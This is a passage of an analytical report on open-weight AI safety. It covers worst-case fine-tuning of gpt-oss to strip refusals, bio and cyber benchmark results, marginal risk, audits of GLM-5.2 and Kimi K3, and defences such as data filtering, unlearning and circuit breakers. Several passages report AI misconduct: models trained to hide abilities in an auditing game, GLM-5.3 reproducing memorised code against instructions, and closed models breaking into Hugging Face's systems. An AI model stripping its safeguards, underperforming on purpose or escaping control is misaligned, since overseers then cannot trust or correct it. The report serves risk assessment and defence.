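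They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what someone might get from the closed model by tricking it.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, it was presumably below High as well.

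### The biology results

OpenAI's four main tests covered practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down, questions about creating biological threats, errors in published laboratory protocols, and errors in unpublished ones. For the last test, PhD scientists wrote out procedures they had used themselves, so that a model could not find the answers online.

Wallace and colleagues give most of their scores in charts. Paper Notes' summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* puts them into numbers. The first three expert levels come from the paper itself, and the last comes from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025):

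| Test | gpt-oss before modification (%) | Modified gpt-oss (%) | Best other open model (%) | o3 (%) | Expert level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 | 76.9 | 80 |
| Creating biological threats | 0.0 | 71.5 | 76.8 | 72.0 | 20 |
| Errors in published protocols | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 39.2 | 54 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

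These numbers are second-hand, and the first row does not match the paper's text, in which modified gpt-oss scores one point higher than o3. The other rows match the text, in which o3 scores higher on the remaining three tests.

The modified model was very good at answering written questions and much worse at working out why an experiment had failed. Early experiments showed that it trailed experts most at finding errors in protocols, so the researchers gave it extra practice at this, but it still fell well short of the experts. This is somewhat reassuring, since someone making a weapon would have to solve practical problems in a laboratory. However, most of these tests use harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones, and nobody knows exactly how much a model with a given score would help an attacker.

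SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more automated tests. On average, modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on these, and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. The finding that gpt-oss stayed below o3 therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own tests. According to OpenAI's model card, SecureBio also probed the models by hand and judged gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall.

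### The hacking results

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and tested it on professional-level puzzles they had held back. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and ended three percentage points below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, where a model has to chain several steps together, every model scored zero unless given hints.

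One reason, according to Wallace and colleagues, is that the original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser did not help much either, because the model did not use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures had little to do with hacking, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches too early. The researchers tried several other ways to improve the model's performance, but none added more than four points.

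By one estimate, the model would need about 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker working on a private machine could make that many attempts to find flaws in public code, but one trying to break into a live system would probably be noticed.

These results are for one model from 2025. Less than a year later, OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face's systems, so the open-weight models of late 2026 might not do as badly.

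### The decision to release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after modification. In the August 2025 version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The abstract of the 2026 version, published at the machine learning conference ICLR, no longer mentions the decision and states only that the results led the researchers to believe the release would do limited new harm.

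The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if o3 was well below High, and in biology it may not have been. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's methods, notes that o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except the one on published protocols. When gpt-oss was released, OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most tests, but they therefore cannot check how close either model was to the thresholds.

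The outside review still improved the study. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang together made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test on published protocols, which had made models look better than they were, and ran all the models again.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

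Outside review matters because a developer that wants to publish a model has a reason not to try too hard to modify it during testing. If its testers modify the model poorly, it looks safer.

### What such a test leaves out

Wallace and colleagues could only use the techniques of 2025, and people can now apply newer ones to the same weights. The researchers also admit that their training data was limited and their software fairly simple, so they may have underestimated what was possible even then.

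Some groups can spend far more than a few million dollars. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The company might mean no harm, but anyone who wanted to misuse the new model would not have to pay for that retraining. OpenAI had ruled this case out of scope.

People can also combine models. One may be better at planning and another at writing code, so two models that each pass a test might do more together than either could alone. Wallace and colleagues mention that combining their model with other language models could have improved their results, but they did not test this.

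Besides fine-tuning, Casper and colleagues list several other kinds of modification, such as merging two models or compressing one, which researchers have studied much less. Even fine-tuning involves so many choices that trying every combination would be impractical, and nobody yet knows which ones testers can safely skip.

Finally, a worst-case test covers only the fields its testers choose. OpenAI's policy treats biological and chemical weapons as one category, but the tests concentrated on biology. Tse and colleagues also count large-scale manipulation as a serious risk, which Wallace and colleagues did not test for.

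### Marginal risk

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would make much difference to what people could already do. Kapoor and colleagues had argued in 2024 that people should judge open models by this difference, which researchers call marginal risk:

*marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it*

Even if a developer doesn't release a model, people can still use search engines, textbooks, closed models and other developers' open-weight models. If the new model only repeats what they can easily get elsewhere, releasing it adds almost no risk, however alarming its answers look. Evidence that a model can explain how a virus spreads is therefore not enough to show that publishing it would be dangerous.

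A model's marginal risk depends on what other models are available, and that can change quickly. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out during testing. The same weights would have had a larger marginal risk a few weeks earlier, but OpenAI concluded that these two models were now good enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

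Wallace and colleagues modified gpt-oss but not its rivals. This was cautious in one respect, because it made gpt-oss look more exceptional than it was, but it is less reassuring about the total risk. If Qwen3 Thinking could match the modified gpt-oss on some tests without modification, a modified Qwen3 Thinking might have been more dangerous than either, and the study did not test one.

Test scores also measure only part of marginal risk, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI built gpt-oss-120b to run on a single graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. If a rival model with similar scores needs several such cards, publishing gpt-oss-120b gives more people access to the same capability.

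### A series of small steps

Marginal risk has a problem when there are many releases. Suppose that ten models come out one after another, and each raises the risk of a serious attack by 5% compared with the level just before it:

*1.05^10 ≈ 1.63*

The risk is now about 63% higher than at the start, although no developer added more than 5%. If society could accept a rise of at most 50%, the ninth release exceeded that limit. Its developer could still have truthfully said that its model added no more than the first one did.

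Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases, each a small step, could bring open models to a dangerous level, and they want developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

Most releases of open-weight models add almost nothing to the capabilities already available because they only match existing models, and ten such releases together still add almost nothing. But open-weight models have clearly become more capable over time, so at least some releases must have added capabilities.

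Another reply is that one developer's restraint achieves little. If a competitor will publish a similar model next month, holding back delays the availability of such a model by only a month. But every developer can say this about the others, so the series can continue even though each decision looks reasonable. The argument seems to support common rules more than it justifies ignoring the total.

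Society's defences may also improve between releases, and open models could help defenders improve them. If each release raised the risk by 5% and defenders then cut it by 5%, the risk would fall slightly each round (1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975) and be about 2.5% lower after ten rounds. However, nobody has measured either rate, and they are unlikely to be the same for hacking as for biology.

The most practical reply is to keep assessing marginal risk and add a fixed limit. OpenAI did roughly this when it checked gpt-oss against its High threshold as well as against other open models. Developers could also compare each new model with what was available on a fixed date, so that earlier releases do not keep raising the baseline. Once public models have passed a fixed limit, refusing to publish another model of the same strength no longer protects anyone, though the limit would still be a reason not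 to publish a stronger one.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 is an attempt to turn these ideas into a procedure. Tse and colleagues ask developers to reason about a range of possible modified versions. For each release, a developer should consider four things:

- where people will run the model, and under what oversight
- who might misuse it
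- what a well-resourced group could get it to do through fine-tuning
- how well society could prevent or withstand the harm

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. A model might therefore become acceptable to publish once companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. Weights spread across borders, though, so a developer would presumably have to consider the countries with the weakest defences.

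Tse and colleagues also want stricter triggers for open models. An open developer gives up filters and monitoring on release, so it should treat its model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed developer would. They leave how much lower to an overall judgement of the four factors. That is understandable given how little anyone has measured, but it gives a developer eager to publish a lot of discretion.

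How the developer releases the model depends on the result of the assessment. The developer can publish the weights if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and the versions others might make. If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages. If the model crosses one of the framework's red lines, the developer should suspend the release. Z.AI says it released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then to customers of its own service, and later to everyone as a download.

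Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much testing a model needs. A model ahead of the best closed models should get the most intensive tests and an independent audit, while one well behind the frontier needs only a simpler evaluation. They also recognise the problem with a series of releases, and ask developers to review periodically whether the overall trend calls for a different threshold. Developers should also repeat the relevant tests whenever they make an important change, for example to the training data or the tools a model can use.

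The framework deliberately leaves out loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk more than closed release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears.

Closed models can also escape their developers' control, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, but OpenAI could switch off the models responsible. Nobody could switch off every copy of an open-weight model. The framework treats this difference as a main reason for caution about misuse, and it seems just as relevant to loss of control.

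### Which developers publish such tests

Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI reported having tested a deliberately modified version. The documentation for these nine models did not mention such a test:

- Alibaba's Qwen3
- DeepSeek-R1
- Google's Gemma 3
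- Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano
- IBM's Granite 3.3
- Microsoft's Phi-4
- LG's EXAONE-Deep
- GSAI-ML's LLaDA-8B
- Z.AI's GLM-4.5

They also found no such tests for six widely used image and video models, although some of the best-documented harms from open release come from modified image models.

Some of these developers may have run tests without publishing them, as Casper and colleagues note. Their survey also predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4, Ergo and the other leading open-weight models of late 2026. Still, in 2025 it was clearly normal to publish a model without publishing a worst-case test. Z.AI did this with GLM-4.5, and a year later it helped write a framework that calls such tests necessary.

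Developers have little incentive to publish tests of modified models. The work is expensive, and a bad result could delay a release or embarrass the company, while a competitor that doesn't test avoids these problems. Casper and colleagues add that there is no standard procedure, so a developer can choose an easy test that makes weak safeguards look strong. For its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI could use the training system it uses for its own reasoning models, and few other organisations have anything comparable. A small developer may be unable to afford a similar study, but its models are usually well behind the frontier, and Tse and colleagues ask for much less testing of such models.

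## What outsiders learn once the weights are public

Most developers do not publish worst-case tests of their open-weight models, but anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run them. Microsoft and the other signatories of the July 2026 letter were referring to this kind of scrutiny when they wrote that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". By late 2026, government institutes, non-profits and security companies had tested several leading open-weight models. Their results give some idea of how much outsiders learn and how much of that depends on having the weights.

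### What the weights add

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares auditing a model to testing a car. Questioning the model through a service is like crash-testing the car, while having the weights also lets an auditor inspect every component. Some services also provide the probability the model gave to each possible next token. Anyone with the weights can calculate these probabilities, so having the weights includes the weaker kinds of access.

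*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains that auditors with a model's weights can attack it more effectively, study its internal workings more thoroughly, and fine-tune it. The paper also describes useful material that weights do not contain, such as the developer's training data, code and internal test results. A developer that keeps its weights private can show this material to an auditor it trusts, who may then learn more about the model than an outsider learns about an open model by downloading it.

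Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, in which testers struggled to spot models that were hiding abilities, also compared different kinds of access. In a practice round with simple models, the testers could only question the models and read their answers. This mostly worked, although they missed one of the two underperforming models. It stopped working in the main game, where the opposing team had trained its underperforming models to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model. The opposing team had also taught some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which confused measurements of the models' internal activity.

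Further training restored the hidden performance only when the testers used a correct example of the task itself. Training on other tasks, or training the model not to refuse, did not work. So an outsider with the weights still has to suspect a particular ability and know what a correct answer looks like. The experiment involved only ten models and one team of testers, so it does not show how often any of these methods would succeed.

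Outsiders with the weights also don't need a model's cooperation. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI could not finish a hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks. Refusals may protect the public, but they prevent an ordinary researcher from finding out what the model could do without them.

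Governments can also get around this with help from closed developers. CAISI has tested versions of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview with their outer filters switched off. The letter's claim about outsiders is therefore more convincing for independent researchers than for institutes that closed developers are willing to help.

### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished testing the model on 8 July and published the results on 17 July in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers instead of using Z.AI's service. It reproduced two of Z.AI's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

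Anyone with similar hardware can repeat these tests on the same weights. Running a model privately also keeps the test questions away from its developer, who could otherwise collect and train on them.

Z.AI had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's scores, in per cent, do not support this:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
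|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench (hacking, public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 looks equal to the American models in mathematics, but all three score so highly that the test can hardly separate them. The gap is much wider on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. In PortBench, a model rewrites a program in another programming language. CAISI wrote the test and has not published it, so no model could have practised on the questions.

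Z.AI had published no results on hacking, resistance to hijacking or refusals, so CAISI's tests filled a gap. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack. Publicly known hijacking attacks, which hide instructions in material such as emails and documents, never worked on it. Other outsiders ran similar tests on Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had released without a safety evaluation.

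However, CAISI did not use the most important power the weights gave it, which was the ability to remove GLM-5.2's built-in safeguards. It therefore describes its findings about misuse as a lower bound. In biology, it measured how often and in how much detail the model answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were correct. The assessment therefore shows that GLM-5.2 is more willing than American models to discuss dangerous biology, but not how much it would help someone.

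### Kimi K3, before and after its weights

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, and TechInformed confirms that the weights came later.

One of the two main tests was ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The score reflects progress through 16 levels, from reaching the faulty code to making the target run any code the attacker chooses.

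The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and copying out data, and the institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
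| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws for which the model could run any code | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Shen (2026) reports the American average on ExploitBench in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and notes that the institutes did not name the models behind it. The institutes tested those models without their outer filters, so the average reflects more capability than the public can normally use. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in this comparison but 21.4% on the same benchmark in CAISI's earlier report, which suggests that differences of a few points may not mean much.

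Kimi K3's one complete attack matters more than its average. If its true success rate is 10%, someone who can try ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). But one success in ten is weak evidence, because it is consistent with a true rate from well under 1% to about 45%.

The simulated network was also an easy target. The institutes gave the model initial access and deliberately built in a route to the goal, and nobody was defending the network or reacting to alerts. They conclude that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

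They had learned all this without public weights, but Kimi K3's hosting arrangement limited which tests they could run. They estimated the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than their estimates for other models.

The security company Irregular later tested a copy of Kimi K3 that it ran itself. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did well on limited technical tasks. It was the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to complete one of the longer attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model had scored zero on that benchmark. On the hardest set of tasks, which involves finding flaws in real software, Kimi K3 made progress but completed none of the tasks.

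Irregular therefore agreed with the institutes that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 and worse than the best closed models. The public weights let Irregular run a wider range of tests without needing Moonshot's help, but the overall assessment did not change.

The institutes published a useful preliminary result a week after Kimi K3 became available. In August, Z.AI delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A delay of that length could also give outsiders time to test a model through the developer's service, when their findings might still affect the release.

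### Whether testers get enough out of unfamiliar models

Testers who know American models well may be worse at finding out what Chinese ones can do. If so, the Chinese models look weaker in tests than they are, and a government that relies on the results will underestimate the abilities of models people can already download.

The institutes accept part of this criticism. UK AISI writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it "likely slightly underestimates" the most that open-weight models can do, because it did not tune its methods to them. It tested GLM-5.2 on 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and the open models still matched the same closed models. This suggests that a small token budget was not the problem, but it does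 not show what fine-tuning might add.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how much small choices in testing can affect a model's scores. CAISI used Z.AI's recommended settings and, for mathematics, Z.AI's special instructions, which asked for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. Mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without those instructions, and a tester who had not found the instructions would have attributed the lower scores to the model.

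Open models ranked much higher in a November 2026 test. The Israeli company A Security created web applications with 14 hidden flaws each and used various models to run its own system of four cooperating agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run, but only GLM-5.3 found every flaw at least once in three runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did worse and cost far more per flaw.

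This shows that a model's ranking can depend a lot on the task and the surrounding software, so a low score in one set-up is poor evidence that an open model will be harmless in another. It doesn't show that the government institutes were wrong, because A Security tested newer open models on a different kind of task, and finding flaws in web applications may be easier than building an attack on a browser.

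Outside tests can overestimate a model as well. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* describes Irregular's evaluation of GLM-5.3, in which the model tried to find flaws in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model succeeded partly by using code it had reconstructed from memory. In a separate test, Irregular told the model not to reproduce remembered code, but it still did. The model may be worse at finding new flaws than its score suggests.

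### Predicting one model's abilities from many

Developers normally predict how a large model will perform by training a series of smaller ones and extrapolating, which is expensive. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed "observational scaling laws", which use models that other people have already trained. They gathered test results for about a hundred public models and found that scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together, so a few numbers can summarise most of the differences between models.

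Within a family of models, such as the different sizes of Llama, such a number *S* rises steadily with the logarithm of the training compute *C*:

*S = a + b log C*

The values of *a* and *b* differ between families, because some developers use their computing power more efficiently. As *S* increases, performance on a harder task stays near zero for a while, climbs quickly and then levels off. An ability that seems to appear suddenly may therefore be predictable from weaker models. Ruan and colleagues used simpler tests to predict how well GPT-4 would do at tasks that require a series of actions.

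Developers of open-weight models usually disclose a model's size and how much text they trained it on, which is enough to estimate *C*. Closed developers often keep these figures secret.

CAISI now uses a related method, item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who take exams. Each model has a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance of success is:

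*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%. CAISI estimated overall capability from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. The method can also fill gaps. For example, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro only some of its hacking puzzles and estimated a score of 32% for the whole set. (With a similar index, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 relative to the closed frontier.)

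The equation's assumption that a better model is better at everything isn't quite true. On ExploitBench, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, but on CAISI's hacking puzzles GPT-5.5 did at least as well, with 70.5% against 65.6%. No single number for hacking ability can explain both results. GLM-5.2's rank also depends on the field. Overall it resembled a closed model from December 2025, but in hacking, for which CAISI calculates a separate scale, it matched one from February 2026.

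This is a serious limitation for anyone worried about one dangerous skill. A developer can train a model heavily in virology without raising its other scores much, and a prediction based on those scores would miss the change. The method is also unreliable for a model that was trained on the test questions or deliberately underperforms, and it cannot reliably predict a sudden advance. UK AISI warns that its results for open models do not show whether future open models will repeat the recent jumps in hacking ability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

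Statistical prediction seems most useful for deciding which models to test first. If a new model's general scores suggest it is good at hacking, an institute can give it priority, but a low prediction is not a good reason to skip the test.

### Nobody sees what happens to the copies

All these tests cover the version the developer published. Nobody, including the institutes that tested the original, can monitor the copies people run or modify on their own machines.

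Outsiders have to rely on rough signs of use, such as downloads. CAISI noted that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in the first month after its release as DeepSeek R1 had in its first month. But one download can serve millions of customers or none.

Another sign is traffic through OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to many models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the American tokens it handled in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. These figures leave out everyone who runs a model on their own machines, so they could "drastically understate" how common Chinese models are, as two US House committees warned in November.

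The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on 20 November 2026 on how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They had investigated for seven months, using document requests, classified briefings and closed meetings, and still found much of the use hard to track. They explain that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

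They looked closely at only three companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Anysphere had built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5. Someone who read an evaluation of Kimi K2.5 might not know that it was relevant to Cursor, or whether the results still applied after Anysphere's training.

Outsiders may learn of harmful use only after an attack. The committees cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

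The committees are less convincing about the security risks of using these models. They warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. Uren calls this "a bit handwavy" because any AI system could have hidden problems, and he is right that the risk is not specific to China. But the committees' point about tracking does not depend on the risk being specific to China, because a company that doesn't know which model is in a product cannot look up that model's evaluations.

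Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists some of the committees' 12 recommendations. The committees want an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, a standard for where companies get their models, and systematic government evaluation of Chinese models. These measures would help hospitals and power companies find out which models they are running, but attackers would not disclose the models they use.

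To address the same problem, Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to check a model file's cryptographic signature. Help Net Security quotes their rule as "establish provenance before behavior", which means finding out where a file came from before testing what it does, since testing the wrong file is of little use. If a file has no signature, Microsoft and Nvidia tell companies to record its integrity as an unresolved risk. They also recommend watching for new variants and for changes on the sites that distribute the model.

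Some companies already do part of this. DoorDash told the committees that it checks model files with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one weight will almost certainly change the code. DoorDash also accepts only secure file formats, because loading a model in some older formats can run malicious code.

A matching hash shows that two files are identical, so CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 apply to any copy with the same hash as the one CAISI tested. If the hashes differ, a company learns only that someone changed the file, not how they changed it or which model they started from. A developer can publish that history and sign the new version, but someone who modified a model for an attack has no reason to do either.

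## Whether limits can be built into the weights

Nobody can monitor or repair every copy of an open-weight model, so a lasting limit has to be in the weights when the developer publishes them. Refusals in current open-weight models do not last, because people can remove them cheaply, as Casper and colleagues report.

A model that refuses a dangerous request still has the knowledge to answer it. Researchers have therefore tried three main ways to build models that lack such knowledge. They leave dangerous material out of the training data, suppress the knowledge so that it is hard to restore, or confine it to parts of the model that the developer can remove before publication.

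### Success as added cost

Enough further training can undo any of these limits, so a limit succeeds to the extent that it raises the cost for the person modifying the model:

*cost of restoring a capability = data + computing + skilled work*

Researchers mostly measure how much computing it takes to undo a limit. They train two models that differ only in the limit, then retrain the limited one on the missing subject and record how much training it needs to match the other model. They report this in tokens, steps (one step is one adjustment of the weights), FLOP or dollars.

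"Catching up" often means reaching the same loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. Loss is useful for evaluating small models because they would often do no better than guessing on exam questions. But it is only loosely related to whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

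An attacker can avoid this cost by using a restored version that someone else has shared, or a different model:

*effective barrier = min(cost of restoring the capability, cost of getting it elsewhere)*

If a similar open-weight model without the limit is already public, the barrier is close to zero however good the limit is.

### Filtering the training data

The best-known test of filtering is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, who trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They wanted some of these models to lack knowledge related to biological threats, and used fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for the dangerous ones. Their full filter had three steps:

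1. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. A simple program searched the training data for these terms. About 92% of documents passed without further checks.
3. A small classifier scored the remaining documents, and the researchers dropped those that scored above a threshold.

The classifier took less than 1% as much computing as training did. The researchers were stricter during the main stage of training and dropped every document that the term search had flagged, about 8% of the total. They used the classifier only for one version of the model, in the shorter final stage of its training.

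The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On biological threat questions without answer options, they did no better than chance. The researchers had also made the multiple-choice test harder to game, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original version.

The researchers then retrained the models on related scientific text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models protected by the best methods that developers can apply after training. Retraining on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either. This matters to honest users, such as a hospital that wants to adapt a model without weakening its safeguards by accident.

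The financial barrier was small. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such retraining run takes about ten hours on a single Nvidia H200 chip, which costs $50 at $5 an hour. They assume that the person already has suitable data and knows how to retrain a model.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. They expect data to be the bigger obstacle. The stand-in dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000, according to their creators, and a dangerous dataset might be harder to assemble. But nobody has measured how much harder, or how good the data would have to be.

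### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract.

The researchers prevented this by adding "circuit breaking", which is further training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous subjects. But none of their defences, including this combination, withstood retraining and supplied information together.

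This weakness may be less serious than it sounds, because someone who already has the right paper can read it without a model. But the test was easy, since each abstract contained the answer. In a real project, the user or the model would have to know which papers to look for and notice when one was wrong. Human experts are better at this than novices, so a model that knows the field may also be better at it than one that doesn't. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether this is true of large models.

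### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

But Casper and colleagues also report that, in OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues found the form of filtering they examined to be ineffective.

One explanation is that the details of the filter matter. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to remove it, which makes filters hard to compare. They also think filtering works better when developers remove a whole field of science rather than a narrow topic. A model trained on everything else in a field may be able to infer some of what is missing.

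Larger models may also need stricter filters, because they can learn more from each document the filters miss. Casper and colleagues call this an open question.

The two studies also tested different attackers. OpenAI's researchers assumed a budget of at least a million dollars and gave their biology model a web browser, while O'Brien and colleagues' retraining runs cost very little. The results do not necessarily conflict, because a filter could work well against a small effort but make almost no difference against a large one.

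### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering has to happen before training, which is inconvenient for a developer that already has a finished model. Researchers have therefore tried to remove knowledge after training, which they call "unlearning". A common method, RMU, trains the model further so that its internal activity moves towards a random pattern on text about the unwanted subject but stays as it was on other text.

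Unlearning usually hides knowledge more than it erases it. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a model that had unlearned biology with RMU recovered after 50 steps of retraining, while models that had never seen the filtered articles took 325 to 350 steps.

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make such removal last by practising against attacks. Their method, TAR, repeats a cycle:

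1. Simulate someone retraining the model on the dangerous subject.
2. Measure how much the simulated attack recovers.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would recover less.
4. Train on ordinary text as well, so that the model stays useful.

Early results seemed promising, but later tests were less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues cite groups led by Qi and Che that found TAR resisted retraining poorly and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of such defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of training examples or more, but the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. One likely reason is that developers train each defence against a narrow range of attacks, and an attacker can choose one outside that range.

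O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false information about biological threats. They had a language model rewrite scientific documents with errors and mixed the altered versions into the last stage of training. This gave no clear protection beyond filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology made the models more familiar with the subject.

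### Suppressing knowledge during training

More recent work does the removal during the original training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed the most medical documents, which made up a fifth of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

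They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model:

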